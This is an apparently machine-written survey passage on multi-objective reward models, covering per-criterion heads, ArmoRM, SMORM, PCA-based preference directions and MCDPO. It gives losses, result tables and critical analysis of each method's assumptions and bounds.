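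Each criterion has its own small network, or head, on top of an existing 2-billion-parameter encoder that turns the prompt and the image into numbers. Zhu and colleagues froze the encoder, so the heads share no trained parameters and labels for typography cannot affect the score for colour. When they adapted the encoder as well, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 52.8%. With only a few hundred pairs per criterion, a shared network can lose more accuracy from overfitting than it gains from flexibility.

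The loss is a Bradley–Terry loss with soft labels and a weight for agreement:

$$L = -w\left[\bar P \log P + (1-\bar P)\log(1-P)\right], \qquad P = \sigma(\tau(r_1 - r_2)).$$

Here $\bar P$ is the share of designers who preferred the first image, $\tau$ is a learned scale, and $w$ is larger when the designers agree more. If four of the five prefer the first image, the loss is lowest when $\tau(r_1 - r_2) = \log 4 = 1.39$, whatever the weight. The weight only determines how much the pair counts compared with others, so a minority cannot outweigh a majority on the same pair, as it can with the strength weight in HelpSteer2-Preference.

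Zhu and colleagues trained on the five designers' labels separately. This can't give about five times as much independent gradient signal, as they say it does, because four labels for the first image and one for the second add up to $-4\log P - \log(1-P)$, which is exactly five times the loss with a soft label of 0.8. They also found no clear difference when they compared hard and soft labels.

The table shows how often the heads predicted the majority's choice. The joint version replaces the two separate scores with a head that reads both images together, like the joint comparison models described earlier.

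| Designers' votes | Share of pairs | Separate scores | Joint head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.3% | 67.7 | 65.3 |
| 4 to 1 | 36.1% | 56.4 | 60.0 |
| 3 to 2 | 46.6% | 55.8 | 60.2 |
| All pairs | | 58.3 | 61.1 |

On average, 74.1% of the designers side with the majority on a pair, so both versions do much worse than a typical designer. Much of the joint head's gain comes from the 3-to-2 pairs, where the label would flip if one designer in the majority switched sides, and it does slightly worse on unanimous pairs. A real improvement should be largest where the designers agree, so the gain may be partly due to chance.

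Nine existing models, including reward models trained on hundreds of thousands of other comparisons, reached at most 54.3%. The training and test images come from the same four generators, so some of the heads' advantage may come from learning which generators the designers tend to prefer. The comparison also lacks a version with one head for all nine criteria, so the results don't measure what the separate heads contributed.

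Each head still combines the preferences of five designers. Zhu and colleagues argue that the designers do not fall into factions, because factions would make majority preferences run in cycles more often than random votes do. They found fewer cycles, but this can also happen with two firm camps. If three designers always rank the images one way and two always rank them the opposite way, the majority follows the three every time and never produces a cycle.

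### Learning the weights from overall preferences in ArmoRM

VL-MDR learns its scores and weights together, while an earlier system, ArmoRM, learns them one after the other. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They started with a reward model of 8 billion parameters, which most of them had helped to train with the Bradley–Terry loss in an earlier project. They froze it and fitted a linear head to ratings on 19 objectives from eight datasets. With a frozen network and a squared error, this amounts to 19 separate regressions, so the regression for honesty leaves out any response with no honesty rating.

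A small network then reads the representation of the prompt and gives each objective a weight $g_k(x)$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Wang and colleagues trained this network alone, on pairs with an overall preference:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y), \qquad L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r))\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a learned scale, starting at 100, that converts gaps between ratings into log odds. It is different from the $\beta$ in RLHF, which sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With $\beta = 100$, a rating gap of 0.02 gives a predicted probability of $\sigma(2) \approx 88\%$ that the higher-rated response is preferred.

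Here, the overall preferences determine how many points of helpfulness equal a point of safety, which Llama 2 left to a hand-written rule. The ratio can differ between a maths problem and a request for something dangerous. A constant added to all of an objective's scores for a prompt still cancels when two responses are compared, but it doesn't in VL-MDR, which passes the scores through a sigmoid. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 differ by 0.24 after the sigmoid, but scores of 3.5 and 2.5 differ by only 0.05.

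The prime on $r'_k$ marks a correction for length. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, and positive weights cannot cancel a bias that nearly all the objectives share. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective's score, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score was uncorrelated with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback's responses. The correction removes length as a shortcut, but it also penalises longer answers that are more helpful.

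ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model whose network it reuses. Chat Hard rose from 65.1 to 76.8 and Reasoning from 86.4 to 97.3, while Chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. Because ArmoRM gained this much without changing the network, the old representation must have contained information that its single head did not use. However, the weights on the objectives were also learned from ten pairwise datasets, and Wang and colleagues did not test fixed weights or a new single head trained on those pairs, so it is unclear how much the 19 objectives contributed.

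### A pairwise head beside a rating head

ArmoRM uses pairs and ratings in separate stages. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) introduces SMORM, which simultaneously trains a Bradley–Terry head on pairs and a second head on several ratings. Each example trains the shared network and only the head it has labels for, so the pairs and ratings need not share any prompts or responses.

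The table gives average RewardBench scores for each head, trained alone and jointly. The pairs come from Unified-Feedback.

| Network and data | Pairwise head, alone | Pairwise head, joint | Rating head, alone | Rating head, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback ratings | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2B, 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
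| Mistral-7B, 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback ratings | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral-7B, 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Both heads improved every time, but the joint models also trained on more data than either single-objective model. A fairer test made the pairs from the ratings, so the joint model saw no new responses. With UltraFeedback and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the pairwise head rose from 52.9 to 56.4 and the rating head from 50.0 to 56.3. Joint training seems to help there too, though all the scores are close to the 50 expected from guessing.

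When SMORM was used for reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling on prompts unlike the training data, responses kept improving as judged by a larger reward model. With the plain Gemma-2B model, they did not. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked less well in best-of-n sampling, because the weak rating model made the average worse.

SMORM can also use learned weights, as ArmoRM does. An 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 with 20,000 rated responses instead of 585,400. But it also trained on the Skywork pairs, and Liu and colleagues had already reached 92.5 by training the same kind of network on those pairs with only the Bradley–Terry loss. A developer who only wanted high pairwise accuracy would have gained nothing from the ratings in this case.

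### What the bounds assume

The theory behind SMORM links the two heads. If $r$ is the pairwise head's score and $\bar r$ the average of the predicted ratings, then for every prompt and response

$$\bar r(x,y) \ge c\, r(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that the representations have limited length, that the data vary in every direction of the representation, that ratings on the whole rise with the overall preference, and that both heads have reached their optimum on unlimited data.

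The inequality is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small, which the theorem does not guarantee. With representations of limited length, all the scores are limited too, so the inequality holds for any two linear heads if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. A higher $r$ also does not imply a higher $\bar r$. For example, with $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, a response with $r = 4$ must have an average rating of at least 1, and one with $r = 2$ must have an average of at least 0, so their averages could be 1.2 and 3, respectively.

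A second bound limits the average error in a predicted preference to $\tfrac14\sqrt{2 \cdot \text{MSE}}$, where MSE is the mean squared error of the individual scores and ¼ is the maximum slope of the sigmoid. The bound holds if the errors on the two responses are independent or tend to have the same sign, but it can fail if they tend to have opposite signs. For example, if both true scores are 0 and the model predicts 1 and −1, the MSE is 1 and the bound is 0.35, but the model predicts a preference of 88% when the true preference is 50%, an error of 0.38.

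The claim that joint training lowers the error of both heads also assumes that a single setting of the shared weights is ideal for both, so that data for either head help to find it. A network too small to serve both objectives well has no such setting, and improving one head can make the other worse. The theory therefore doesn't cover networks this small, although this is the case a developer would most want it to cover.

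### When there is only an overall label

Most preference datasets record only which response the annotator preferred. These labels can train a total score, but they cannot determine its parts, however many labels are collected. If the total is $r_1 + r_2$, adding any function of the prompt and response to $r_1$ and subtracting it from $r_2$ leaves every total, and therefore the loss, unchanged. For example, if $r_1$ scores helpfulness and $r_2$ scores safety, a total gap of 1 between two responses could be a lead of 2 in helpfulness and a deficit of 1 in safety, or a lead of 0.5 in each.

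Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, nevertheless try to extract several objectives from 550,000 such pairs. For every pair, they subtract the representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, $z = h_c - h_r$. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction becomes a head, without further training of the network. A few comparisons from a new user determine each head's weight for that user.

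The directions by themselves carry little information about preferences. The method uses the average of $zz^\top$, which does not change when the chosen and rejected responses are swapped, because swapping them only turns $z$ into $-z$. If the average difference is subtracted first, as the method normally requires, the labels affect the result only through that average. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the sign of each direction is arbitrary and describe the link to preference learning as approximate. Their derivation assumes that the average difference is zero. The mean Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the head's weights are all zero, because the loss is convex, so minimising it does not single out any direction.

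The directions can still be useful because some of the ways responses tend to differ matter to people. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, one of the first 100 directions ordered 96.4% of test pairs about humour correctly, compared with 69.0% for a single trained head. For user-friendliness, the best direction reached 79.8%, compared with 50.6%. Luo and colleagues picked the best direction for each quality on the test pairs themselves, which inflates the figures. With about 80 pairs, the best of 100 heads with random outputs would score around 64%. The humour result is far above that, so the direction contains real information, but finding it required pairs labelled for humour. On RewardBench as a whole, the best direction scored 73.5% and the single head 73.3%.

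Principal component analysis also returns only directions that are at right angles to each other, and the directions for real objectives need not be at right angles. If accurate answers tend to be longer, the directions for accuracy and length overlap, so the analysis cannot return both.

### Objectives as part of the request

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to attach heads to. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces MCDPO, which instead gives the labels to an image generator as an input. For each pair, a list $\gamma$ records whether the chosen image wins, loses or ties on each of five objectives. The loss is the usual direct preference optimisation loss with $\pi(y \mid x,\gamma)$ in place of $\pi(y \mid x)$, plus the same term with the images swapped and every win and loss in $\gamma$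 reversed. If image A is more beautiful and image B matches the prompt better, the generator learns to favour A when given "win" for beauty and "lose" for prompt match, and B when given the reverse. After training, a user can set every objective to "win".

People supply only one of the five labels, the overall preference, and existing scoring models supply the other four. Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 in several ways on about 180,000 pairs. They measured how often each trained version's images beat the original model's, averaged over six automatic scores.

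| Training pairs | Ordinary method | MCDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.7 | 81.1 |
| Only pairs without conflicts | 78.7 | |
| Only pairs with conflicts | 59.0 | 77.0 |

MCDPO learned almost as much from conflicting pairs as from random ones, while the ordinary method learned little from the conflicting pairs. Discarding those pairs closed most of the gap. Four of the six evaluation scores also supplied training labels. On the other two, MCDPO scored 82.9 and 76.7, compared with 79.2 and 76.6 for training on the filtered data.

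An easy objective can also keep the generator from learning a hard one, since all five share a sigmoid and a network. Once the generator gets a pair right on beauty alone, the loss is low and the gradient for matching the prompt nearly vanishes. Jang and colleagues counter this by randomly changing some entries of $\gamma$ to ties during training. Without this step, the win rate for beauty rose from 91.8% to 96.0%, but the win rate for matching the prompt fell from 57.6% to 49.2%, slightly worse than the original model.
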